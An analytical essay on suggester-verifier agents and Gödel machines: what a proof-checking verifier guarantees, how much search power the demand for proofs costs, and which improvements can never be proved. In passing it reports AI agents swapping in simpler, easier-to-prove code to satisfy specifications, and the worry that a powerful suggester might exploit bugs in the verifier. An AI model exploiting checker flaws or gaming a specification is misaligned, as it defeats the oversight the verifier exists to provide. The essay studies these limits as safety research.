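# Does demanding proofs forfeit the power of an agent's search?

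## What does the agent do, and what does its guarantee promise?

A suggester-verifier agent is an AI system that splits every decision between two programs. The *suggester* is a powerful search program that nobody fully trusts. It proposes an action and supplies a mathematical proof that the action is at least as good as the default action set by a rule called the *fallback policy*. The *verifier* is a short, simple program that checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

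Fallenstein and Soares described the design in 2014, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They were studying programs that rewrite their own code, and they wanted a setting in which such a program has to justify a rewrite before making it. The design could also let people use a very capable search program without understanding how it works, because a harmful proposal should lack a valid proof and so be rejected. But some excellent proposals will also lack one. How much of the suggester's strength the agent can still use depends partly on deep facts about logic and partly on mundane ones, such as how long the agent has before it must act.

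Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces the agent's division of labour to LCF, a 1970s theorem-proving program in which an untrusted front end produced evidence and a small trusted core checked it. Amin applies the same pattern to a programming language that can modify itself, with a language model as one possible source of proposed changes. Each change needs a proof that it leaves existing behaviour intact. The checker accepts a change that makes "(2 3 4)" mean "multiply these numbers", since addition still works as before. A change that would double every numeric result has no such proof, so the checker rejects it.

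### Proofs, and why checking them is easy

A *formal theory* consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. For example, one rule derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The encyclopedia entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires a mechanical way to decide whether a given statement is an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares use the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can express nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

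*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines a *proof* as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A *theorem* is any statement that has a proof. Checking a proof takes no insight. A small program can go through the sequence and verify that each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

Finding a proof means choosing what to write on each line. With ten options per line and thirty lines, there are 10^30 sequences to try, while checking any one of them takes thirty steps. A good search program does far better than trying them all, but finding a proof remains harder than checking one. Suber points out in *Gödel's Proof* that a typical theory strong enough for arithmetic has an effective test for whether something is a proof but no effective test for whether a statement is a theorem. A suggester that has searched for a year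 without success may be one step from a proof, or no proof may exist.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that finding it took months of repeated, expert-guided work. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one checker got through the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80. Neither run required anyone to understand the argument. A suggester-verifier agent relies on this, so the trusted verifier can stay simple however clever the untrusted suggester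 becomes.

### One decision, step by step

In Fallenstein and Soares's setting, the agent makes one observation, *o*, from a finite set and picks one action, *a*, from another. An action includes both what the agent does to the outside world and the internal state it leaves itself in, so rewriting its own code counts as an action (whether it can trust the resulting agent is a separate problem). A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of taking action *a* after observing *o*, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The definition of EU contains essentially the whole *world model*, the formal description of the environment that the proofs take as given.

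In an invented example, a weather station has to send a storm warning. The outcome is worth 1 if the warning arrives and 0 if it does not, and the fallback policy is to send it by radio.

1. The observation *o* arrives: a storm is coming. The fallback policy fixes the default action, fallback(o), which is to use the radio.
2. The suggester runs. It returns either an error or an action together with a proof. Here it proposes sending the warning by radio and by satellite as well.
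3. The verifier checks the proof line by line and confirms that it ends in the *target theorem*, the statement EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), for this observation and this action.
4. If the proof passes, the agent sends the warning both ways. If the suggester returned an error or an invalid proof, the agent uses the radio alone.

Suppose that, according to the world model, the radio works with probability *p*, the satellite works in a fraction *q* of the cases where the radio fails, and using both loses no utility and disturbs neither. The default then has expected utility *p*, and the proposal has *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. The target theorem is that the difference, (1 − *p*)*q*, is not negative. This follows because *p* and *q* both lie between 0 and 1.

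Nobody had to know *p* or *q*. Fallenstein and Soares can therefore say that they never suppose anyone evaluates EU for a particular observation and action. The suggester and the fallback policy must be runnable programs, but EU only needs a definition in the language of the theory. That helps a great deal, because computing an action's expected utility in a world of any complexity is usually infeasible, while comparing two actions is sometimes feasible. Schmidhuber makes the same point with the example of a program that could double the speed of one of its own subroutines. It may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile over a long lifetime, whatever its exact benefit.

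Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, wrote the whole procedure in three lines of pseudocode, but it is harder to build. They worked in Botworld, a simulated grid world whose robots can inspect and reprogram one another, and the suggester's proofs had to include an internal copy of Botworld and its utility function. They judged that a self-improving agent of this kind looked possible, and estimated that the remaining work would take 4 person-years, in addition to the more than 25 that had already gone into the underlying tools.

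### What follows if the theorems are true

The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the agent ends up taking the fallback action. Then it does exactly as well as the fallback policy, because it did the same thing. Suppose instead that it takes the suggester's action *a*. Then the verifier has accepted a proof of EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)), and if the theorems of the theory are true, the inequality holds. Either way,

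EU(o, the action taken) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

The argument assumes nothing about how the suggester works or what it is trying to achieve, so the design can tolerate an untrusted one. But the argument does require the theory to be consistent. If the axioms contradict each other, every statement has a proof, including the target theorems, and the verifier will accept anything.

The guarantee also depends on how EU is defined. If the satellite transmitter jams the radio, the proof above is still valid, but the station may do worse than it would have with the radio alone. Mathematicians face a milder version of this problem when they check that a formal statement means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, Lean's shared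 library of vetted mathematics, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Kumar and Fallenstein's verifier receives the observation, the default and the proposed command along with the proof, so it can work out which statement needs proving, and the suggester can't substitute an easier one. But no reference library exists to compare EU against. The guarantee covers only expected utility as the world model defines it, and an action that is better in expectation can still turn out worse on a particular occasion.

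The verifier must also be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a proposal that fails the required standard, and a bug can make it unsound. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found during 2026 in Lean's trusted core and other checkers, when AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it had been asked to prove, though Breitner had not seen one try without explicit instructions to do so. His answer was a checker that has been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a proof of a false statement. This agent's verifier should probably meet the same standard, because the suggester is a powerful search program and could find the verifier's flaws.

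Even if all of this holds, the guarantee is only a lower bound. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted systems that are "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The verifier and the fallback policy handle the "not destructive" part, while any benefit has to come from the suggester. The fallback can be as modest as "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

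The guarantee requires little. The fallback action always passes, since EU(o, fallback(o)) is at least as great as itself, and the proof takes about a line. A suggester that always proposes the default satisfies the guarantee, and so does one that always crashes. The radio-and-satellite plan passes even if the satellite is dead and *q* is zero. The verifier only compares one proposal with one default, so a third channel that would get every warning through has no bearing on whether it accepts the two-channel plan. The guarantee also sets no upper limit, so if a suggester finds the best possible action and a proof for it, the agent can take that action.

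### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003 and named after the logician Kurt Gödel, is an earlier, related design. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program, such as a standard learning algorithm, alongside a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what its builders know about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for the time spent computing. The searcher generates pairs of a candidate replacement program and a proof. When it finds a proof that switching to the replacement is worthwhile, the machine switches, and the new program may overwrite everything that came before, including the proof searcher.

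To decide whether a change is worthwhile, a suggester-verifier agent compares it with a default action, while a Gödel machine compares it with carrying on as it is, which includes searching for other rewrites. For example, the current program might earn 50 points if left alone for good, and the searcher might have found a rewrite that earns 60. A suggester-verifier agent whose default is to leave the program alone for good could accept the rewrite, given a proof that it earns at least as much as the default. A Gödel machine could not accept it if a little more searching would turn up a rewrite worth 90, because waiting would then be the better choice.

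This stricter comparison lets Schmidhuber prove what he calls a global optimality theorem: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for its searcher to find an alternative. The rewrite is optimal only relative to that searcher, so the theorem does not take into account even very good rewrites that the machine would never have proved useful. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with "at least as high" in place of "higher", which brings the target theorem closer in form to the one Fallenstein and Soares use but still compares the rewrite with continued search. In their terms, a Gödel machine is roughly a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to go on being one, which has its own difficulties.

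### Good, provably good, and proved good in time

Both designs act only on what they can prove, so for any observation we distinguish three sets of actions. An action is *good* if its expected utility is at least that of the fallback action. It is *provably good* if the theory contains a proof of this, however long, and *proved good in time* if the suggester finds such a proof before the agent must act. Every action proved good in time is provably good, and if the theory's theorems are true, every provably good action is good. But some good actions may have no proof, and some proofs may not be found in time.

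The weather station example illustrates both gaps. Suppose the world model places the radio's reliability between 0.6 and 0.9 and that of an old telephone line between 0.5 and 1. In fact the radio works 70% of the time and the line 99%. Using the line is a good action, much better than the default, but no proof of this exists because the axioms allow the line to be less reliable than the radio. Now add a network of 200 relays whose failure rates the axioms do specify, and suppose they imply a reliability of 0.95. That is above the radio's upper bound of 0.9, so using the network is provably good. But a proof that checks every combination of working and broken relays has 2^200 cases, and unless the suggester finds a shortcut, the storm will arrive before the proof is finished.

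Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that a realistic one must also ignore those it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. He adds that these limits should not worry anyone, since humans could not do much without a proof either. That seems too hasty. A station operator with a logbook full of successful calls would pick up the telephone without a proof, and would be right to. *Darwin Godel Machine*, which describes a later self-rewriting system, calls the demand for proof impractical and tests changes by experiment instead.

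The best available action is always among the good ones, since no other action, including the fallback, beats it. But it may have no proof, or none that the suggester can find before the deadline. The agent then has to settle for the best action it can prove by then, and the question is how much worse that action is than the best one available.

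## How can a loss of search power be measured?

Comparing an agent that needs proofs with one that doesn't takes some unit of search power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed one in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank every possible outcome from worst to best, and work out what share of them is at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Then

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

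Search power is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the agent hit a target half the size. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter and scores 2 bits. By the method in *How to measure optimisation power*, a solution that would take a million random tries to match scores 19.9 bits.

Yudkowsky also applies the measure to plans, using the fraction of possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high. That version suits this agent, whose verifier compares actions by expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* proves that ranking outcomes instead can give fewer bits to an action with higher expected utility. Suppose half of all outcomes are worth 0, one in 1,024 is worth 1, and the rest are worth 0.9. An action that is sure to bring 0.9 scores 1 bit. A coin flip between the best and worst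 outcomes scores 5 bits on average (10 for the best, 0 for the worst), though its expected utility is only 0.5. Ranking actions by expected utility puts the certain 0.9 first.

### The choice of baseline

The score depends heavily on the baseline used to calculate the share. Suppose the weather station's radio works 70% of the time, and this time the warning gets through. If the baseline is what usually happens under the fallback policy, this success had a 70% chance anyway and is worth about half a bit. If the baseline is a station that transmits random signals and produces a correct warning one time in a million, the same success is worth about 20 bits. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem".

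*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests comparing agents with a reference agent that lets the world run its default course. The fallback policy could serve as this reference, but it supplies only one action per observation, and a ranking needs many. The distribution from which the suggester draws candidate actions is a more convenient baseline here.

The choice of baseline matters less if we only want to know how much search power is lost by requiring proofs. If the suggester's actions all lie in the top millionth of possible actions, and are typical of that top millionth, then switching to a baseline of all possible actions adds about 20 bits to the agent's score, with or without proofs. The loss in bits stays the same, but it becomes a smaller percentage of the score. For example, a loss of 4 bits out of 10 is 40%, while 4 out of 30 is 13%.

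The measure also ignores effort, as readers of Yudkowsky's post objected. An agent that finds an action after a thousand careless guesses scores the same as one that finds it with a single insightful guess. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems. He offers the measure as a standard to reason with, and the calculations below use it that way.

### What a proof filter costs

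The numbers in this example are invented. A suggester draws 1,024 candidate actions at random from its stock. All of them are at least as good as the fallback action, which scores 0 bits, so a perfect judge would reject none. An agent that doesn't need proofs takes the best candidate. On average, the best of N random draws lies in the top 1/(N + 1) of the stock, so the best of 1,024 scores about 10 bits.

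*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) provides another way to get 10 bits. Drawing N answers from a language model and keeping the best one shifts the distribution of answers by at most log N in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For 1,024 draws, the maximum shift is 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms.

Suppose the agent may take only a candidate that has a proof, and that one in 16 candidates has one, independent of its quality. About 64 of the 1,024 candidates remain. The best of 64 scores about 6 bits instead of 10, so the loss is log₂(16) = 4 bits. The suggester could recover those bits by drawing 16 times as many candidates, since 16,384 draws would leave about 1,024 with proofs. This doesn't account for the work of finding the proofs.

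If only 1 candidate in 1,024 has a proof, the agent will find one usable candidate among 1,024 on average. The chance that it finds none is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, or about 37%, and then the fallback acts. Otherwise, the agent usually has only one or two candidates to choose from, so it does little better than a random draw from the stock.

*How to measure optimisation power* objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. The harm from losing 4 bits therefore depends on how much better the harder-to-find solutions are. In the example, if the candidates' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 1,024 averages 0.999 and the best of 64 averages 0.985, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But if each extra bit doubles the value of the result, as it might in a field where a few discoveries are worth far more than all the others, the agent that needs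 proofs gets a sixteenth of the value it could have had.

### When quality and provability are linked

So far, proofs have been scattered among the candidates at random. Suppose instead that only the worse half of the candidates have proofs. That is a much larger share than 1 in 16, but half of all candidates are better than the best provable one, so the score is about 1 bit, however long the search runs.

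A weaker link between rank and provability also reduces search power. Suppose each candidate's chance of having a proof equals the share of the stock ranked above it, so the chance is 50% for a candidate in the middle and 1% for one that only 1% of the stock beats. Half of all candidates still have proofs. Among N draws, about N*t* candidates come from the top share *t* of the stock. Their average chance of having a proof is *t*/2, so about N*t*²/2 of them are provable. That number reaches one when *t* = √(2/N). For 1,024 draws, *t* is about 4.4%, which corresponds to 4.5 bits of search power.

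| Candidates with proofs (invented cases) | Score after 1,024 draws | Score after about a million draws |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| A random half | 9 | 19 |
| A random 1 in 16 | 6 | 16 |
| A random 1 in 1,024 | about 1 | 10 |
| Half, with proofs rarer towards the top | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| The worse half | 1 | 1 |
| The better half | 10 | 20 |

In four of these rows, half of the candidates have proofs, yet the scores after a million draws range from 1 bit to 20. The link between quality and provability therefore matters more than the share of candidates with proofs. It also determines how the loss changes as suggesters improve. The loss settles at a fixed number of bits if proofs are scattered at random, but if they are rarer among better candidates, it grows from 5.5 bits to 10.5 as the search gets a thousand times longer. In that case, the strongest suggesters lose the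 most.

There is good reason to expect a negative link between how well a plan performs and how easily it can be verified, because the best plans are often novel or intricate, and intricate things are hard to prove anything about. Binary search, which halves the remaining range at every step, takes about 20 steps to search a sorted list of a million entries, while a scan from one end may take a million. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, point out that the scan is much easier to verify, because a proof about binary search has to keep track of intervals and index bounds throughout. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes similar trouble with graph algorithms, whose correctness often depends on properties of the whole graph. According to Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, correctness is usually easiest to prove for programs that never change their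 data in place, and those programs often run slower.

A suggester that has to produce proofs may drift towards suggestions that are easier to prove. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had a coding agent write optimizations for a compiler, the program that translates source code for a machine. When the agent had to prove that an optimization would be correct on every input, it chose less efficient algorithms and data structures and repeatedly narrowed what the optimization covered. These proofs also took roughly ten times as much development effort as the alternative, in which the compiler produces a certificate for each program it translates. A suggester-verifier agent is closer to the certificate case, because its target theorem concerns a single observation and a single action. It may therefore face less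 pressure than Rinard's agent did when proving optimizations correct on every input.

A positive link is also plausible, because simple plans made of well-understood parts tend to be both dependable and easy to reason about. A better action also beats the fallback by a wider margin, so a cruder estimate is enough to show that it is better. If the axioms imply that the radio works at most 90% of the time, a rough calculation that puts another channel above 93% is enough, but a channel that works 90.1% of the time needs a precise calculation.

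Some proved programs also perform very well. *LARK* (2026) tested verified GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. In one programming language, they beat the fastest vendor library on 11 of the 14 kernels that had one, and ran 1.46 times as fast on average. Requiring proofs evidently didn't confine that search to slow code. It may still have reduced speed, since the comparison is with existing libraries and not with the best unproved kernels the same search could have found. The link between ease of proof and performance is probably positive for some kinds of problem and negative for others, and in software it seems to turn negative when ease of proof influences the choice of algorithm.

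### Searching for the action and the proof together

The calculations above treat the proof requirement as a filter, with the suggester finishing 1,024 plans and only then looking for proofs. Proofs are hard to find this way. When models are given correct code and a specification to prove it against, the best result that *VeriContest* (2026) reports is 13.82%, from GPT-5.5. But the agent's design doesn't require a filter. Fallenstein and Soares ask the suggester for an action and a proof and leave open how it finds them, so it can look for the proof while it is still making the plan.

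In another invented example, a plan has ten steps, and at each step half of the options keep a proof possible while the other half rule it out. One finished plan in 1,024 is then provable. A filter that draws 1,024 finished plans makes 10,240 choices and gets one usable plan on average. A suggester that can check each step as it goes throws out a bad option at once, so it needs about two tries per step, or 20 per plan. With the same 10,240 tries, it finds about 512 provable plans. If quality is unrelated to provability, the best of those scores about 9 bits, compared with about 1 bit for the filter.

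*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of this kind for writing programs in Dafny and Coq, two languages with proof checkers. The search extends a program piece by piece and runs the checker on the unfinished text. If the checker finds a failure, no continuation can repair it, so the search drops the whole branch. On 15 problems, with a budget of 5,000 tokens (the chunks of text a language model produces), the average success rate was over 30 percentage points higher than when the same model wrote whole programs and the checker ran afterwards. The whole-program method never succeeded in Coq on that budget.

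Joint search can also exploit the many actions that are equally good. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list. It can split the list into a first element and a remainder and call itself on the remainder, or it can go through the list carrying a running maximum, with the same result. The proof for the first version follows the specification case by case, but the proof for the second needs an extra lemma about arbitrary starting values, which are not in the specification. A filter that receives the second version needs the harder proof, whereas a joint suggester can write the first version and lose nothing. If each version independently has a 1 in 16 chance of having a proof, and the best plan has 100 equally good versions, the chance that at least one of them has a proof is 99.8%.

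Li and colleagues tested the idea by having language models plan the program and its proof together before writing either. In comparison runs, the models planned only the program and were told not to think ahead about the proof. With joint planning, the models solved between 3.3 and 8.3 percentage points more tasks, depending on the benchmark. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact gains are uncertain. But every task specified an algorithm or speed to aim for, and a solution counted only if it complied, so the models could not have gained those points by switching to worse algorithms.

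Li and colleagues added their instruction because without it agents could meet a specification with impractical programs, including ones whose running time grows exponentially. *Vero* (2026) compared agents that had to prove specifications for supplied code with agents free to write their own. On one linked-list library, Claude Sonnet 5 proved all 109 specifications with its own code and 81 with the supplied code. On munkres, a package for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest cost, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the original algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to reason about. The target theorem leaves the same loophole, since it requires only that an action be no worse than the fallback. A joint suggester must also rank its provable plans by quality, or it may choose the first one that is easy to prove.

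*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports a much bigger gain from joint generation, from 5.5% to 44.5% in one comparison. However, its system wrote the specifications along with the code, whereas a suggester can't choose its own target theorem.

Training one model to do both jobs can backfire. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a small language model to solve school maths problems in a form that a weaker model could check. It got 22.3% of the answers right, against 57.0% for a model trained only for correctness. When another model rewrote the more accurate model's solutions into checkable form, accuracy stayed at 56.9%. The checker was a language model, not a proof checker, and Kim and Lee say that the combined model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. Still, the result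 supports giving a suggester separate planning and proving components that pass problems back and forth. Gloeckle and colleagues' system works in roughly this way. When one of its provers judges a claim about the code unprovable, another component revises the code and keeps whatever proofs still apply.

Rewriting alone can't replace that revision step, because a maths solution can change its form and keep its answer, but an action with no proof may have to become a different action. If all the provable actions are in the worse half of the stock, joint search reaches the same limit of about 1 bit as the filter, but sooner.

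## Which good actions have no proof?

Whatever theory the verifier uses, some true statements have no proof in it, and some of those statements can be about which action is better. Kurt Gödel published the general result, his first incompleteness theorem, in 1931. If a consistent theory has a mechanical test for its axioms and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in it.

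Some computer programs run forever even though the theory contains no proof that they do. If it contained a proof for every such program, you could find out whether any given program halts by running it while going through all possible proofs, shortest first. Either the program would halt or a proof that it never halts would turn up. But Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can settle this question for every program.

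A good action can lack a proof when its value depends on whether a program halts. Suppose the weather station could hand its transmitter over to a new control program, and that doing so beats the default exactly if the new program never halts. If the program runs forever but this can't be proved, handing over the transmitter is a good action whose target theorem has no proof.

### A program that is good only if rejected

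*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to automatic checks on self-improvement. In its model, an agent is a program that scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A check takes the current program and a proposed replacement, and always finishes with a yes or a no. A check is sound if it accepts only replacements that score higher than the current program, and complete if it accepts every such replacement. The paper's Theorem 1 is that no check is both sound and complete.

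To prove it, they take a current program that scores 0 and build a replacement that runs the check on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If the check accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0.
- If the check rejects the replacement, the replacement outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. If the check accepts this contrary program, the program scores 0, so the check isn't sound. If the check rejects it, the check has rejected a real improvement, so it isn't complete.

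The result also holds for any other score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some programs score higher than others. As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no general method can decide any nontrivial property of what programs do. They add an explicit example that defeats the check. Making the check random doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input. Keeping the check's code secret makes the contrary program harder to write, but the program still exists.

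Theorem 2 also rules out even the weaker goal of finding one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one. In the proof, the first entry on the list is a contrary program that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other entry is a copy of the current program. The first entry is worthless if the searcher picks it, but if the searcher picks a copy or nothing, it misses a real improvement.

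A suggester-verifier agent with a deadline is a check in this sense, because it always either accepts a proposal or falls back. If its verifier is sound, the agent must reject its own contrary program, which is therefore good. But the program halts and outputs 1, so a transcript of its run proves that it scores 1. The transcript contains the suggester's entire failed search, so the suggester could not have written it out before the deadline. Theorem 1 therefore shows that some good actions are never proved good in time. Showing that some improvements have no proof of any length takes a different argument.

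### Why a proof checker misses infinitely many improvements

Moser and colleagues make that argument by comparing two lists. One contains every pair of a current program and a replacement that a proof-checking verifier would accept if given the right proof. A computer with unlimited time can produce this list by generating all possible proofs and writing down each pair whose target theorem one of them proves.

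The other list contains every true improvement, and no computer can produce it. Suppose a replacement program outputs 1 immediately. It improves on the current program exactly when the current program never outputs 1, so a complete list of improvements would identify every program that never outputs 1. You could then find out whether any given program ever outputs 1 by running it while watching the list. Eventually, either the program would output 1 or its replacement would appear on the list. But this is a version of the problem Turing showed to be unsolvable.

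The lists therefore differ, and since a sound verifier accepts only true improvements, its list must leave some out. It must leave out infinitely many, because if it left out only a thousand, a programmer could add them by hand and have the complete list, which is impossible.

In this example, running the replacement proves that it outputs 1, but there may be no proof that the current program never will. This gives designers a reason to choose a fallback that is easy to analyse. If the fallback provably scores 0, every improvement on it has a proof under this score, because a program that outputs 1 does so after finitely many steps. Such a fallback isn't always enough, because if programs score 1 for never crashing, a proposal may deserve a 1 even if there is no proof that it never crashes.

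### When every improvement has a proof

These results rely on programs that can run indefinitely. In Theorem 3, Moser and colleagues restrict each candidate to *T* steps, consider only *B* proposals, and limit the time spent generating each one. A searcher can then run every candidate and return the first that beats the current program. It never returns a program that isn't an improvement, and it always finds an improvement if the proposals include one and all arrive within their time limits. The contrary program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself and couldn't finish within *T* steps.

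However, the guarantee now covers only the score after *T* steps. A program that would output 1 at step *T* + 1 counts as a failure, and a series of accepted changes can lower the score that programs would get without the time limit.

Moser and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that interact with an environment for a fixed number of rounds. They assume finitely many actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing time per round, and probabilities and rewards that are fractions a program can calculate. Expected utility is then a finite sum of fractions, so comparing two actions takes only arithmetic, and whenever one action is at least as good as the other, there is a proof that it is. With 10 possible observations per round and 20 rounds, the sum can have 10^20 terms.

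A weaker condition is enough for strict improvements. Suppose the theory can prove estimates of both expected utilities to any precision we ask for. That is, for every margin of error *ε*, however small, it can prove that EU(o, a) is within *ε* of some fraction *x*, and that EU(o, fallback(o)) is within *ε* of some fraction *y*. Let the action really be better than the fallback by *δ*. The estimates can each be off by *ε*, so *x* − *y* is at least *δ* − 2*ε*. The theory can prove that the true difference is at least *x* − *y* − 2*ε*, and therefore

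EU(o, a) − EU(o, fallback(o)) ≥ x − y − 2ε ≥ δ − 4ε.

If *ε* is less than a quarter of *δ*, the provable bound *x* − *y* − 2*ε* is positive, and the target theorem follows. For example, suppose the default is worth 0.70 and the proposal 0.71, and take *ε* = 0.002. In the worst case, the estimates are 0.702 and 0.708. The theory can then prove that the default is worth at most 0.704 and the proposal at least 0.706.

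An action that exactly ties with the fallback may still have no proof that it is good, because no finite precision can distinguish a difference of zero from a very small loss. For example, an action might do exactly as well as the fallback, except that it loses 2^−n if a certain program halts at step *n*. The loss can be estimated to any precision by running the program for long enough. If the program never halts, the loss is zero and the action is good, but proving this requires proving that the program never halts. For some programs that never halt, the theory has no such proof.

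If an action is exactly as good as the fallback, the agent loses nothing by missing it. So if the theory can prove estimates to any precision, the agent loses no expected utility merely because some statements have no proof. It could still lose a lot by failing to find proofs that exist, especially when the margin is small and the estimates have to be very precise.

One way to satisfy the condition is to give later rounds less weight, as Fallenstein and Soares do in one version of their agent. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, everything after round 100 carries less than 0.003% of the total weight, so a proof can ignore those rounds and allow for a small error. The condition fails if utility depends on whether something *ever* happens, with no discount for delay. It also fails if the axioms don't determine a probability, as with the weather station's telephone line. Even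 then, some target theorems have proofs, including the one for the radio-and-satellite plan.

### Useful actions that nobody has proved good

Cryptography is probably the most important practical example. Suppose an agent has to open a dam's floodgates, and the default is to send a technician. The suggester proposes sending the order over the internet with an RSA digital signature, which is secure only if factoring large integers is very hard, as is assumed (Recht, 2026, *Cryptopocalypse*). The order would arrive immediately, but anyone who could factor the key could forge an order and flood the valley. To prove that the proposal is at least as good as the default, the suggester must bound the chance of forgery.

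Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A general proof would also settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still described that question as open on 28 November 2026. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that factoring is hard, because factoring could be one of the easier problems in NP.

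An unproved statement may still be provable, however. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years before Alpöge's proof. For RSA keys of a given length, we can ask whether any attack program up to a certain size and running time breaks more than one key in a million. This question has a provable answer because there are only finitely many programs and keys to try, although trying them all would take far too long.

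People have used RSA for decades without such a proof, but recent events offer some support for more caution. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for two problems, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, and concludes that they no longer count as hard for a quantum computer. Some of the main encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers assume that these problems are hard. An agent that insisted on proofs would never have relied on that assumption.

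The practical damage so far is small, though. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers found the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged a faster move to the new quantum-resistant standards and suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap. Both the new standards and the larger keys depend on unproved assumptions. An agent that refused to make such assumptions would have missed nearly fifty years of useful cryptography to avoid a failure that has not yet done any known harm.

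The designers could add an axiom that forgery is rare, which might make the proof easy, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as that axiom.

An agent can also have trouble proving that it should build a successor that checks proofs in the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares would like the agent to argue that the successor will act only on proved theorems, that those theorems are true, and that the successor will therefore do at least as well as the successor's fallback. But the theory would have to prove that whatever it proves is true, which implies that it is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, the theory can't even prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" for a single statement unless it can already prove that statement. The agent would therefore first need a proof that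 no action is worse than the successor's fallback, which is usually false. It can still justify a successor that uses a weaker theory, or examine case by case what a particular successor would do.

### Schmidhuber's replies

Schmidhuber remarks that humans can't do much without a proof either. If he means that they can't *act* without one, RSA is another counterexample. He could instead mean that they can't *prove* anything the machine can't, and a theorem in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) bears on that claim.

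They use strict definitions. A system is *safe* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is safe. It is an *AGI* only if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no safe and trusted system is an AGI in this sense.

The simplest case involves a deterministic system that always finishes and judges whether programs halt. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers "halts", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe system can't answer "halts", because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes the system is safe can follow this short proof, but the system can never give the correct answer.

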